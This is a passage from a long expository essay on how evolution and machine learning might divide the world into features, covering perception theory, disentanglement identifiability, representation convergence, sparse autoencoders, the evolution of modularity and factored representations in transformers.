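The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further. In his interface theory, the objects we perceive are like icons on a computer screen, which help us act but don't resemble what lies behind them. Evolution rewards perceptions that help an animal survive and reproduce, whether or not they are accurate.

Suppose an animal chooses between territories with water levels from 1 to 8. Both drought and flooding are dangerous, so the levels are worth 0, 1, 6, 9, 9, 6, 1 and 0. The animal sees each territory as one of two colours. If one colour means levels 1 to 4 and the other means 5 to 8, both colours are worth 4 on average, so seeing the colour doesn't help the animal choose. If one colour means levels 3 to 6 and the other means the rest, the colours are worth 7.5 and 0.5 on average. The second scheme is much more useful, though it groups a fairly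 dry territory with a fairly wet one.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues generalise this argument. They compare perceptions tuned to payoffs with perceptions that represent the most likely true state of the world. With n possible perceptions, they find that the payoff-tuned strategy does strictly better for at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) of all payoff functions, or about 78% when n is 10. The calculation gives every payoff function equal weight, including those whose values vary at random, so we can't infer from it how often the result holds for real animals.

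Critics have also questioned the assumption that perception serves a single goal. An animal that sometimes wants to drink and sometimes wants dry ground for a nest does better if it can tell low water from high. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible goals require that inflexible perceptual systems produce veridical representations*, simulated perception that had to serve several independent goals. As the number of goals increased, the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate perception disappeared. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion applies only to animals guided by a single cue, because an animal that combines several sources of information has to work out how things are before it can judge what is useful.

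These replies make it likely that animals with varied needs track real properties of their surroundings. But as the parcel example shows, several sets of real properties may work equally well.

### Why data alone may not fix the features

Perhaps an agent could find the right features by ignoring rewards and describing its data as well as possible. Whether this works depends on identifiability, that is, on whether the data and the agent's assumptions together allow only one set of features.

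Suppose a program draws faces using two independent settings, x for the width of the face and y for the size of the smile. Each follows the same Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. The probability density of any combination is proportional to

exp(−(x² + y²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

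u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

For example, x = 3 and y = 1 become roughly u = 2.83 and v = 1.41, and the squares sum to 10 in both cases. The new settings are also independent and Gaussian, but each changes both the width and the smile. An agent that sees only a collection of faces can't tell which pair of settings the program used.

If both settings are instead spread evenly over the same range, their combinations fill a square, and the directions of its sides reveal the original axes. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, uses such non-Gaussian distributions to recover the factors, but it assumes that the data are weighted sums of them. If the factors can combine in any way, the original axes are again ambiguous, because we can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching.

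*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors mix all the originals and produce exactly the same data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

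The theorem applies to learners with no further assumptions, and later work has found several assumptions that make the answer unique, apart from the order and scale of the features. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2021) assumes that factors usually change very little from one video frame to the next, with occasional large changes. If the width goes from 3 to 5 while the smile stays at 1, only x changes, but u goes from 2.83 to 4.24 and v from 1.41 to 2.83. Over many frames, x and y describe the changes more sparsely than u and v do, so a learner that expects sparse change can recover x and y.

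Pairs of images that share some factors can help similarly, and so can interventions that change one factor directly. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024) shows that intervening isn't always necessary. For example, a collection selected for smiling faces can be enough to learn about smiles, without making anyone smile. Zheng, Xie and Zhang likewise argue in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that machines can recover true concepts by comparing varied observations, as people do.

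Language models may partly recover the concepts behind text without special data. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that text comes from hidden concepts, that the context almost completely determines these concepts, and that the possible next words are varied enough. It proves that, under these conditions, a model trained to predict the next word represents a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts. The theorem doesn't provide a way to separate the mixture, so although the model has the information about the concepts, it may not have a separate part for each one.

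All these results require an inductive bias, just as judgments of similarity do according to the ugly duckling theorem. But the assumption that factors change one at a time can be true or false of the world. If it is true, the agent has a reason beyond habit to prefer one division to another.

### Do different AI models converge?

If the world strongly favours one set of features, separately trained networks should arrive at similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They expect networks to converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and handle more tasks, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

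Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. For each captioned picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured what fraction matched. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the fraction reached only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 for a thousand pictures, so the agreement is real, though most of the ten still differ. They leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

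Later studies have narrowed the claim:

- Tjandrasuwan, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, found that convergence depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. When each contained useful information that the other lacked, better performance didn't always bring more agreement.
- Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise simply because networks are bigger. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the models still agreed about which inputs were close neighbours.
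- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement fell substantially when they used millions of samples instead of about a thousand. This is a harder test, because the nearest neighbours in a larger collection differ only in fine details. The models seem to share broad categories more than subtle distinctions.

Even a perfect score would show only that two models represent the same things as similar, not that they divide the world into the same features. For example, rotating the settings for width and smile changes both features but leaves the distance between any two faces the same, so every face keeps its nearest neighbours.

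Researchers look for individual features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They choose the size of the dictionary and hope that each item corresponds to a concept the model uses.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same models. When they moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some added missing information, showing that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, while others were finer versions of items it already had. The larger dictionary didn't consist of basic units, because another autoencoder could break its items into parts. For example, an item for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

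Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few items at once, which helps explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", but a dictionary of nine can use a single item for "blue square", which is sparser. With a large enough dictionary, a sparse autoencoder can therefore move towards having one item for each combination, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

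Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 items on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

Kirchner used condensation to compare sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The autoencoder scored better on children's stories, where one of its features responded to the opening "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis scored better when the shared information was which of 50 words had come first. With only four yes-or-no features, the autoencoder detected four particular words, while principal component analysis split the 50 words into broad groups. Which method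 divided the text better depended on the kind of information the words shared.

Kirchner has not yet tested whether two representations that score well agree in the way Eisenstat's theorem predicts. The low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found doesn't settle the question, because they matched features one to one. Eisenstat's theory allows a concept in one description to correspond to several in another, as the positions in the random walk do.

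## How could evolution produce decomposition?

Several ways of dividing up the world may suit an animal equally well, but its ancestors never compared them. Selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce now, so a design with separate parts can't spread merely because it will be easier to improve in a million years. Biologists and computer scientists have proposed several solutions to this problem, most of which explain modularity, the separation of an organism's own parts. Explaining how an animal comes to describe the world by features takes a further step.

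### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often phone them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

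Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker is fitting any one part. On average, completing an assembly of n parts then takes this many fittings:

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Tempus has to complete one assembly of 1,000 parts, while Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten: 100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself.

| Chance of interruption per part | Fittings for Tempus | Fittings for Hora |
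|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

With one interruption per hundred parts added, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, though nine in ten attempts reach the full ten parts. When interruptions are rare enough, Tempus is slightly faster because Hora has more pieces to join.

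Simon concludes that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. No watchmaker is necessary, because parts can come together at random and the stable combinations will last. Simon warns against taking the numbers literally, and offers a more extreme example. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever any one dial is right, the burglar can solve each dial separately and needs only about 500.

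The parable assumes stable units without explaining where they come from. It also covers only how things are put together, not how they work afterwards. The gears of a finished watch may all turn together, whichever watchmaker built it. Likewise, an animal could have evolved in stages and still have a brain in which every part affects every other.

### The genomic bottleneck

An animal inherits its genome, not its parents' brains, so the instructions for whatever it can do at birth have to fit in the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

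The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all. This is very little for a lookup table of behaviour. A table with one yes-or-no response for every combination of 32 on/off features would take 4.3 billion bits, and a 33rd feature would make it too big for the genome. Even the small black-and-white images of handwritten digits had 784 such features.

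The genome can't list the brain's connections either. Zador counts 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 10^11, so the whole list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Small animals don't face this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which of them connect to which would need 302², or about 90,000, entries. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits. Zador accepts that in such a case the genome could contain such a table. In larger animals, the genome has to contain rules for growing connections, and each rule has to apply to many neurons. Brains do seem to reuse wiring patterns. For example, the parts of the cortex that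 handle vision and hearing have similar circuits.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far such rules can compress a network that does something useful. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate those weights. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. With about 2,000 parameters, it produced a network that recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 98% for an ordinary trained network. At a compression of more than a thousandfold, the generated network still recognised 79%.

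The compressed network also seemed to use different features. Many of the patterns that the uncompressed network responded to looked like particular digits, while those in the compressed network looked more like edges, which could be useful for recognising many kinds of image. But when Shuvaev and colleagues retrained the compressed network to recognise clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights.

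A larger network trained on colour photographs did better. Its first two layers, regenerated from their compressed form, gave a network a better start on reading house numbers than an exact copy of them did. Starting from its last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. So compression can preserve what is general in a network's early features, but it doesn't make specialised features general.

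In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues apply the method to a network of identical modules that has to remember a string of bits. Each added module lets the network remember one bit further back. With 80 neurons in each module, connecting 39 modules in a chain takes 38 × 80 × 80 = 243,200 weights. When a small network generated these weights, the number of parameters to train hardly grew as the chain got longer. The links between different modules also came out much alike, whereas links trained directly had nothing in common. The bottleneck therefore encouraged reuse, but Hamidi and colleagues had divided the network into modules in advance.

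Both experiments used gradient descent, so they show that compact wiring rules can work, but not that natural selection would find them. The bottleneck may also be less rigid than it looks, because genome size can evolve. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. A human genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small for the list of connections, so Zador's main conclusion, that the wiring must have a short description, still holds. But as the adding machine with the scrambled total showed, a short description need not have a separate part for each feature. The bottleneck also limits only what an animal is born with, and a large brain can store many particular cases during its life.

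### Keeping a mutation's effects in one place

A limit on size doesn't explain why genes that affect the eye shouldn't also affect the legs. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argue that this separation matters because evolution searches by random changes. A system is evolvable if random changes improve it at least occasionally, and not every system is. In 1959 the computer scientist Richard Friedberg tried to evolve programs by randomly changing their code, but the changes scrambled what the programs did. John Koza succeeded in 1992 by exchanging whole branches between programs instead.

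Suppose an animal has ten traits, and any change to a trait is as likely to do harm as good. A mutation that affects only one trait is harmless half the time, but one that affects all ten is harmless only one time in 1,024. In a complex animal that is already well adapted, nearly every improvement to one trait would therefore damage another. Wagner and Altenberg call a design modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function.

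In one example, experimenters switched on a gene called *eyeless* in the wrong parts of developing fruit flies, which then grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had a cornea and light-sensitive cells that responded electrically to light. Changing where one gene was active had produced the whole organ in new places without disturbing the relations between its parts.

Modularity makes later improvements easier, but an individual gains nothing from improvements that its descendants might make. Wagner and Altenberg consider several ways in which selection could produce it anyway:

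- One trait is under pressure to change while the others are under pressure to stay the same. Mutations that disconnect the changing trait from the rest are then useful at once. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, selection did alter the effects of mutations in this way, but the process went on for about 4,000 generations. Meanwhile the trait itself had changed enormously.
- A gene variant that makes good mutations more likely spreads along with the mutations it helps to produce. Sexual reproduction tends to break up this partnership, because it reshuffles genes in every generation.
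- The genome gains new genes at random and keeps those that improve one trait while disturbing the others least. Over time, the surviving genes are the ones with narrow effects. Simulations of growing genomes did become modular like this.

Wagner and Altenberg say that too little is known to judge how plausible these accounts are. The benefit may also be smaller than the ten-trait example suggests, since a mutation can do more good than harm. The geneticist H. Allen Orr had predicted that complex organisms adapt more slowly than simple ones. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, found that restricting each mutation to some of the traits reduced this disadvantage only to a limited extent.

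Modules also have to group the right traits. If a new food requires both a longer beak and a stronger stomach, a species whose genes change both at once may adapt faster than one whose genes change each separately.

### Goals that change but share parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that changes in the environment could select for the right modules. One of their tasks uses an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on each side. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. A network has to report whether there are objects on both sides, and after some generations the goal changes to reporting whether there is an object on either side. The two goals combine the same subproblems differently, so Kashtan and Alon call them modularly varying goals.

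Simulated evolution toward a fixed goal usually produces networks that aren't modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) reports that even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves extra connections that improve its score and make its modules less distinct. When the goals alternated, the networks evolved a module for each subproblem, and only the connections between modules had to change after each switch.

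In a modular network this change can be tiny. Suppose one unit outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another does the same for the right. A final unit adds the two outputs and a constant b, and outputs "yes" if the total is zero or more. The first two outputs sum to 2 for two objects, 0 for one and −2 for none. The network therefore requires objects on both sides if b = −1 but only one object if b = 0, so a single mutation that changes b can switch it from one rule to the other.

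Switching between environments can also push a lineage towards separation in the first place. Suppose an organism receives two signals and responds with a × (first signal) + b × (second signal). In one environment both signals are 1 and the best response is 1, so any a and b that sum to 1 are optimal, including 0.5 and 0.5. In another environment the signals are 1 and −1 and the best response is still 1, so a − b must equal 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 work in both. If a population at 0.5 and 0.5 takes the shortest route to a solution for the second environment, it arrives at these values and never needs to change again. Neither environment alone would have made it ignore the second signal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, used a model simple enough to solve exactly to explain why changing goals can also make evolution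 much faster.

However, the result depends on how the simulation models mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares two kinds of mutation under modular goals. Modules evolved when mutations multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 leaves it close to zero, so weak connections stay weak, whereas adding 0.5 makes a strong connection at once. The paper argues that multiplication is the better model of real mutations.

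In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, hosts evolve against parasites, so the pattern of gene activity that selection favours keeps alternating. No combination of settings made the hosts' gene networks more modular. The experiment differs from Kashtan and Alon's because the whole pattern changed at each switch, leaving no shared subproblems to preserve. But modularity also failed to evolve when only half of the genes were involved. Changing demands alone are therefore not enough to produce modularity.

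The evidence from nature is also uncertain. Parter and colleagues found that bacterial species from variable environments tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* has since questioned that result. Even if the correlation holds, it doesn't show that the environments changed in the way the theory needs, with old subproblems in new combinations.

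A related proposal doesn't require goals that keep changing. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, point out that the same set of genes has to produce different activity patterns in different parts of the body. If the lineage gains a new pattern and must keep the old ones, separate groups of genes keep the patterns from interfering with each other. This could explain modularity in the development of plants and animals, whose needs don't constantly fluctuate.

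### The cost of connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that modules can evolve even if the goal never changes. Connections between neurons take material to build and energy to run, and longer ones take more of both. A network that keeps its connections few and short may end up modular as a side effect.

They used the eight-pixel retina, and the goal was always to detect objects on both sides. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs under each of two conditions. In one condition, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favored networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but only a quarter of the time.

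Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score, Q, which is the share of a network's connections that fall within groups minus the share expected by chance. They divided each network into the groups that gave the highest Q. If a network splits into two equal halves, chance would put about half of the connections inside them, so a Q of 0.42 would mean that 92% of the connections are internal, and a Q of 0.18 would mean 68%.

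| Result | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that separated left inputs from right | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a unit that solved each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
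| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues took only networks that had already reached a perfect score and switched them to the other goal. The networks that had evolved under a penalty for connections adapted roughly 20 times faster, even though they had never been selected for adaptability.

Losing connections more often didn't have the same effect. When mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, but connections carried no penalty, the networks stayed non-modular. Clune and colleagues also mapped the best scores they could find at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. They found networks with perfect scores at almost every combination, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties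 were all modular.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to modules within modules. Even on a task with a hierarchical structure, networks became hierarchical only when there was a connection cost.

This is the best-supported of the mechanisms, since a network with less wiring has an immediate benefit and good evidence shows that real nervous systems limit their wiring. It is less certain to apply to networks of genes, which have no physical wires. Clune and colleagues suggest that regulating a gene with many others might also be slow or use extra resources, but they leave this for future work.

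The modules also don't always match the task. In 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the best division of the network didn't separate the left inputs from the right. Clune and colleagues also tried a task with no natural halves, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Connection costs still made the networks more modular, though less so than on the original task. So a modular brain doesn't prove that the organism's world has separate factors, or that the organism has found them.

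### Do evolved agents represent features?

Wiring is only indirect evidence of what an agent represents. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, measured representation directly in agents that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fall diagonally, so the agent has to work out both how big a block is and which way it is moving. The agent has four sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of the eight patterns it can receive reveal the block's size, so to do well it has to compare sensor readings from different moments.

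The measure, R, is the information that the agent's internal states M carry about the environment E beyond what its sensors S show at the time:

R = I(E : M | S)

Suppose a certain sensor pattern occurs equally often with small and large blocks. If an internal unit is on for large blocks and off for small ones, it adds one bit of information, so R is 1. If the unit only copies a sensor, R is 0. R is also 0 for things like a camera, which stores a great deal about a scene, but only what was in its input.

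Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller, neural networks and networks of logic gates called Markov brains, each in 200 runs of 10,000 generations. R rose along with performance in both, but rose further in the Markov brains. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains made the right choice from all 80 starting positions, while the best neural network did so from 77. The Markov brains' movements also came to depend less on their current sensor readings and more on their internal states.

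At the end of the runs, the Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55. For the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suspect this is because neural networks of this kind formed memories less easily. R therefore doesn't reliably predict performance in every kind of agent.

The experiment is evidence that selection can produce internal states that carry information about features such as size and direction. But the researchers chose the features, describing the world with four yes-or-no facts: whether a sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large, and which way it was moving. A high R also doesn't mean that an agent stores these facts separately. Two agents could store the same facts but divide their memories differently, as the delivery robots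 did, and they would have the same total R.

### Can evolution generalise?

An evolved design might also work in environments its lineage has never encountered. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015), by Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues, studies this possibility using ideas from learning theory, including overfitting, in which a learner fits its past examples but fails on new ones.

Suppose a lineage has alternated between cold mountains, where long legs and thick fur are best, and warm plains, where short legs and thin fur are best. It could evolve one genetic switch that changes legs and fur together, or a separate switch for each. Both designs suit the two past environments. If the mountains become warm, a lineage with separate switches can get long legs and thin fur with one mutation, but a lineage with the single switch has to evolve a new way of developing, because its switch is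 overfitted to the past environments.

But as long as legs and fur change together, the single switch does at least as well as separate ones, and it needs only one mutation for each move. Selection can't favour separate switches for being useful in environments that haven't occurred. The networks that learned the round hill from points with matching signs had the same problem. Something else has to favour separation, such as a history with more varied combinations or a fitness penalty for connecting the traits.

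*The Genomic Code* (2024) suggests that the genome's form could help evolution produce decomposition. It compares the genome to a compressed model from which development generates an organism. In this comparison, genes and their interactions form a network, and evolution adjusts the strengths of its connections. The paper argues that this indirect description is more robust and easier to evolve than a direct list of the organism's traits. Such a description would make useful variation more likely, but only if it happens to vary in the same ways as the environment.

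### Modules that nobody selected

All these explanations rely on some advantage, immediate or eventual, in having modules or in what produces them. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* contrasts such explanations with those in which modules are a by-product of how evolution works. Gene duplication is the main example. When a mutation copies a group of closely interacting genes, the result is two groups, each with many internal connections and few to the other. This makes the network more modular before selection has acted on the duplication.

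Duplication can also separate functions that used to share a gene. For example, a gene might be active in both the eye and the gut. After a duplication, either copy can do both jobs, so a mutation that stops one copy from working in the gut does no harm. If another mutation later stops the other copy from working in the eye, the animal needs both genes, and each has one job. Neither mutation had to be an improvement. Selection may keep the arrangement, and later mutations can adjust the eye without affecting the gut.

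This doesn't rule out the other mechanisms, and Clune and colleagues suggest that modules which arise as a by-product could later persist because they make adaptation easier. But some of the modularity of living things may simply result from how copying mistakes accumulate, which makes it weaker evidence that modularity is generally needed.

### Do modular worlds produce matching minds?

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, makes the stronger conjecture that if the world consists of parts that affect one another only through simple summaries, evolution should tend to produce organisms whose own parts match the world's. For example, a new habitat may offer different food without changing the air, so an animal benefits from a digestive system that can change without affecting its lungs. Wentworth also expects an agent's model of the world, even if only implicit, to have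 the same structure as the world.

He cites Kashtan and Alon's simulations as support, along with Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. The simulations show that modules can come to match subproblems when the goals recombine those subproblems. The theorem adds little, because its "model" need not have parts.

In *Evolution of Modularity*, an online essay about Kashtan and Alon's work, Wentworth asks why organisms are modular when the designs produced by simulated evolution usually aren't. Wentworth's answer is that some parts of a natural environment change while others stay the same, whereas most simulations have a fixed goal. Clune and colleagues also used a fixed goal but found that penalizing connections was enough to produce modularity, which offers another answer.

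Wentworth hopes to see the conjecture proved, but no one has proved it yet. A proof would need to specify how the environment varies and what kinds of mutation occur, because both affected the simulation results. It would also have to connect an organism's physical parts to its knowledge. Having lungs separate from its stomach doesn't give an animal separate ideas of air and food, and an animal whose brain lacks distinct modules might still know which of the two is scarce.

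A direct test could evolve agents in worlds with different factors, keep the penalty on connections the same, and check whether the agents' internal parts follow the factors. The retina experiments come closest. With a penalty on connections, networks were more modular on the task that had two halves than on the task that didn't, and just over half of them divided their inputs along the line between the halves. The researchers had also separated the two groups of inputs in space along that line, so selection for short wires alone might have produced the division. To test this, Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs. The networks remained about as modular as before, with a median modularity score (Q) of 0.35.

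## How does training turn raw data into features?

Unlike evolution, gradient descent doesn't depend on random mutations to find improvements. It also allows a cleaner experiment, in which researchers build an artificial world out of known factors, train a network on the raw data that world produces, and check whether the network's internal states develop parts that match those factors.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

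Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. Most are transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to it.

Predicting well often requires keeping track of something hidden. Suppose a process has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step it has a 70% chance of staying in its current state and a 15% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state 60% of the time, and each of the others 20% of the time. An observer who knows these rules but not the starting state can assign a probability to each state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. The observer should give the first state a probability of 60% after seeing one A, and 73% after two. If the second symbol is B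 instead, the probabilities of the three states are 32%, 51% and 17%.

The three probabilities sum to one, so two numbers specify a belief state, and we can draw it as a point in a triangle. For a process of this kind, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the symbols alone and found the same fractal in a plane within its 64-dimensional residual stream. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, so they hadn't just found a plane that could display any shape they looked for.

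A second process emitted two random bits, then a third that was 1 if the first two differed. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore learned more than the next-bit predictions it was trained to make. But each network in these experiments tracked only one process, so the results couldn't show whether a network would divide the world into parts.

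### Five processes in one stream of tokens

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues ran five hidden processes at once. Three were of the kind described above, with three symbols each. The other two imitated a small quantum system and had four symbols each. At every step, they merged the five outputs into one token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens.

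Each token stands for five outputs, but nothing in the data marks them as separate parts. Under one numbering, token 347 stands for the outputs 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, while token 346 stands for 1, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The two differ in only one output, but the network receives them as unrelated labels. It can learn what they share only from the way tokens follow one another.

A joint representation of the five processes needs 242 dimensions, one fewer than the 3⁵ combinations of states, while a factored one needs only two for each process, or ten in all. (The quantum-like processes have no list of three states, but a belief about one of them also takes two numbers, so the totals are the same.)

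If the processes are independent, factoring loses no information, because each token contains one output from each process and the network can update its belief about each process separately. This also holds when the processes influence one another, as long as they are conditionally independent given the token. In a second experiment, the rules of each process depended on the outputs of those before it. The token reveals those outputs, so an observer who sees it can tell which rules applied and still update each belief separately.

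### What the trained networks contained

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to read all five beliefs from the trained network's residual stream. A joint representation would also contain all five, so they tested whether the representation was joint or factored by counting how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. A joint representation would need 135 by this measure, and a factored one ten. The untrained network used about 100. The number fell below ten early in training, then levelled off at 11. It settled at ten when the processes influenced one another in a chain.

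The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the complete joint representation, but networks with 480, about twice what that representation needs, gave similar results. Lack of room therefore doesn't seem to be why the main network factored the world.

The factored world hypothesis also predicts that the directions representing one factor will be orthogonal (at right angles) to those representing another. The network can then update its estimate of one factor without changing its estimates of the rest. To test this, the researchers varied the outputs of one process while keeping the other four fixed, and recorded which dimensions of the residual stream changed. The five processes used 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they shared very few. For all ten pairs of processes, the overlap between one process's two main directions and the other's fell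 sharply during training.

Factoring began in the embedding, a table where a transformer looks up a list of numbers for each token before its first layer runs. After training, the 432 entries varied in only about 12 dimensions, as we would expect if each entry is a sum of five pieces, one for each output. The pieces for an output with three possible values vary in two dimensions, and those for an output with four vary in three, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The network still had a lookup table, but its entries shared 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 17 different pieces, much as the holiday offers in the booking program shared the worth of a sea view.

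These parts are directions in the residual stream, not separate groups of units. A single unit can contribute to all five beliefs, so the result doesn't show that the network's wiring is modular. It does show more than the theorems about capable agents, which are consistent with a memory that gives every combination its own number.

### When factoring makes predictions worse

A factored representation was the most compact one that allowed perfect prediction of these data. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones to test whether networks would still factor their representations when doing so made predictions less accurate.

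In a simpler case, two hidden switches are each equally likely to be on or off. Half the time, a token shows the true state of both switches. Otherwise, it shows one of the four possible combinations at random. An observer who sees "both on" should give that combination a probability of 62.5% and each of the other three 12.5%. Each switch is then on with a probability of 75%, but multiplying the two probabilities gives only 56% for both. The separate probabilities leave out a link between the switches. A token that is wrong about one switch is more likely to be wrong about the other, because a random token carries no information about either.

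The researchers tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. In every case, the network's representation settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although a larger one would have predicted better. With noise of up to 5%, the representation changed little after that. With 10% or more, it slowly spread into more dimensions and recovered some of the missing information. Even at 50%, the final representation looked more like the factored one than the joint one.

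Shai and colleagues take this as evidence for the factored world hypothesis, that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate, low-dimensional parts even when another representation would be more faithful. The result also fits a weaker claim, that transformers learn the most useful patterns first. Learning how each factor behaves on its own improves predictions a great deal, while learning the links between factors adds less. A transformer could therefore learn the factored representation before a more faithful one, even without a preference for separate parts.

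The results were weaker for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, ten accounted for 95% of the variation, as in the transformers. In one with 64 dimensions, it took about 16. LSTMs, which have extra controls over what the memory keeps, spread the variation over more dimensions even when they had only 32. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, still learned something closer to the factored one. The researchers don't know whether the differences come from the architecture or from the course of training.

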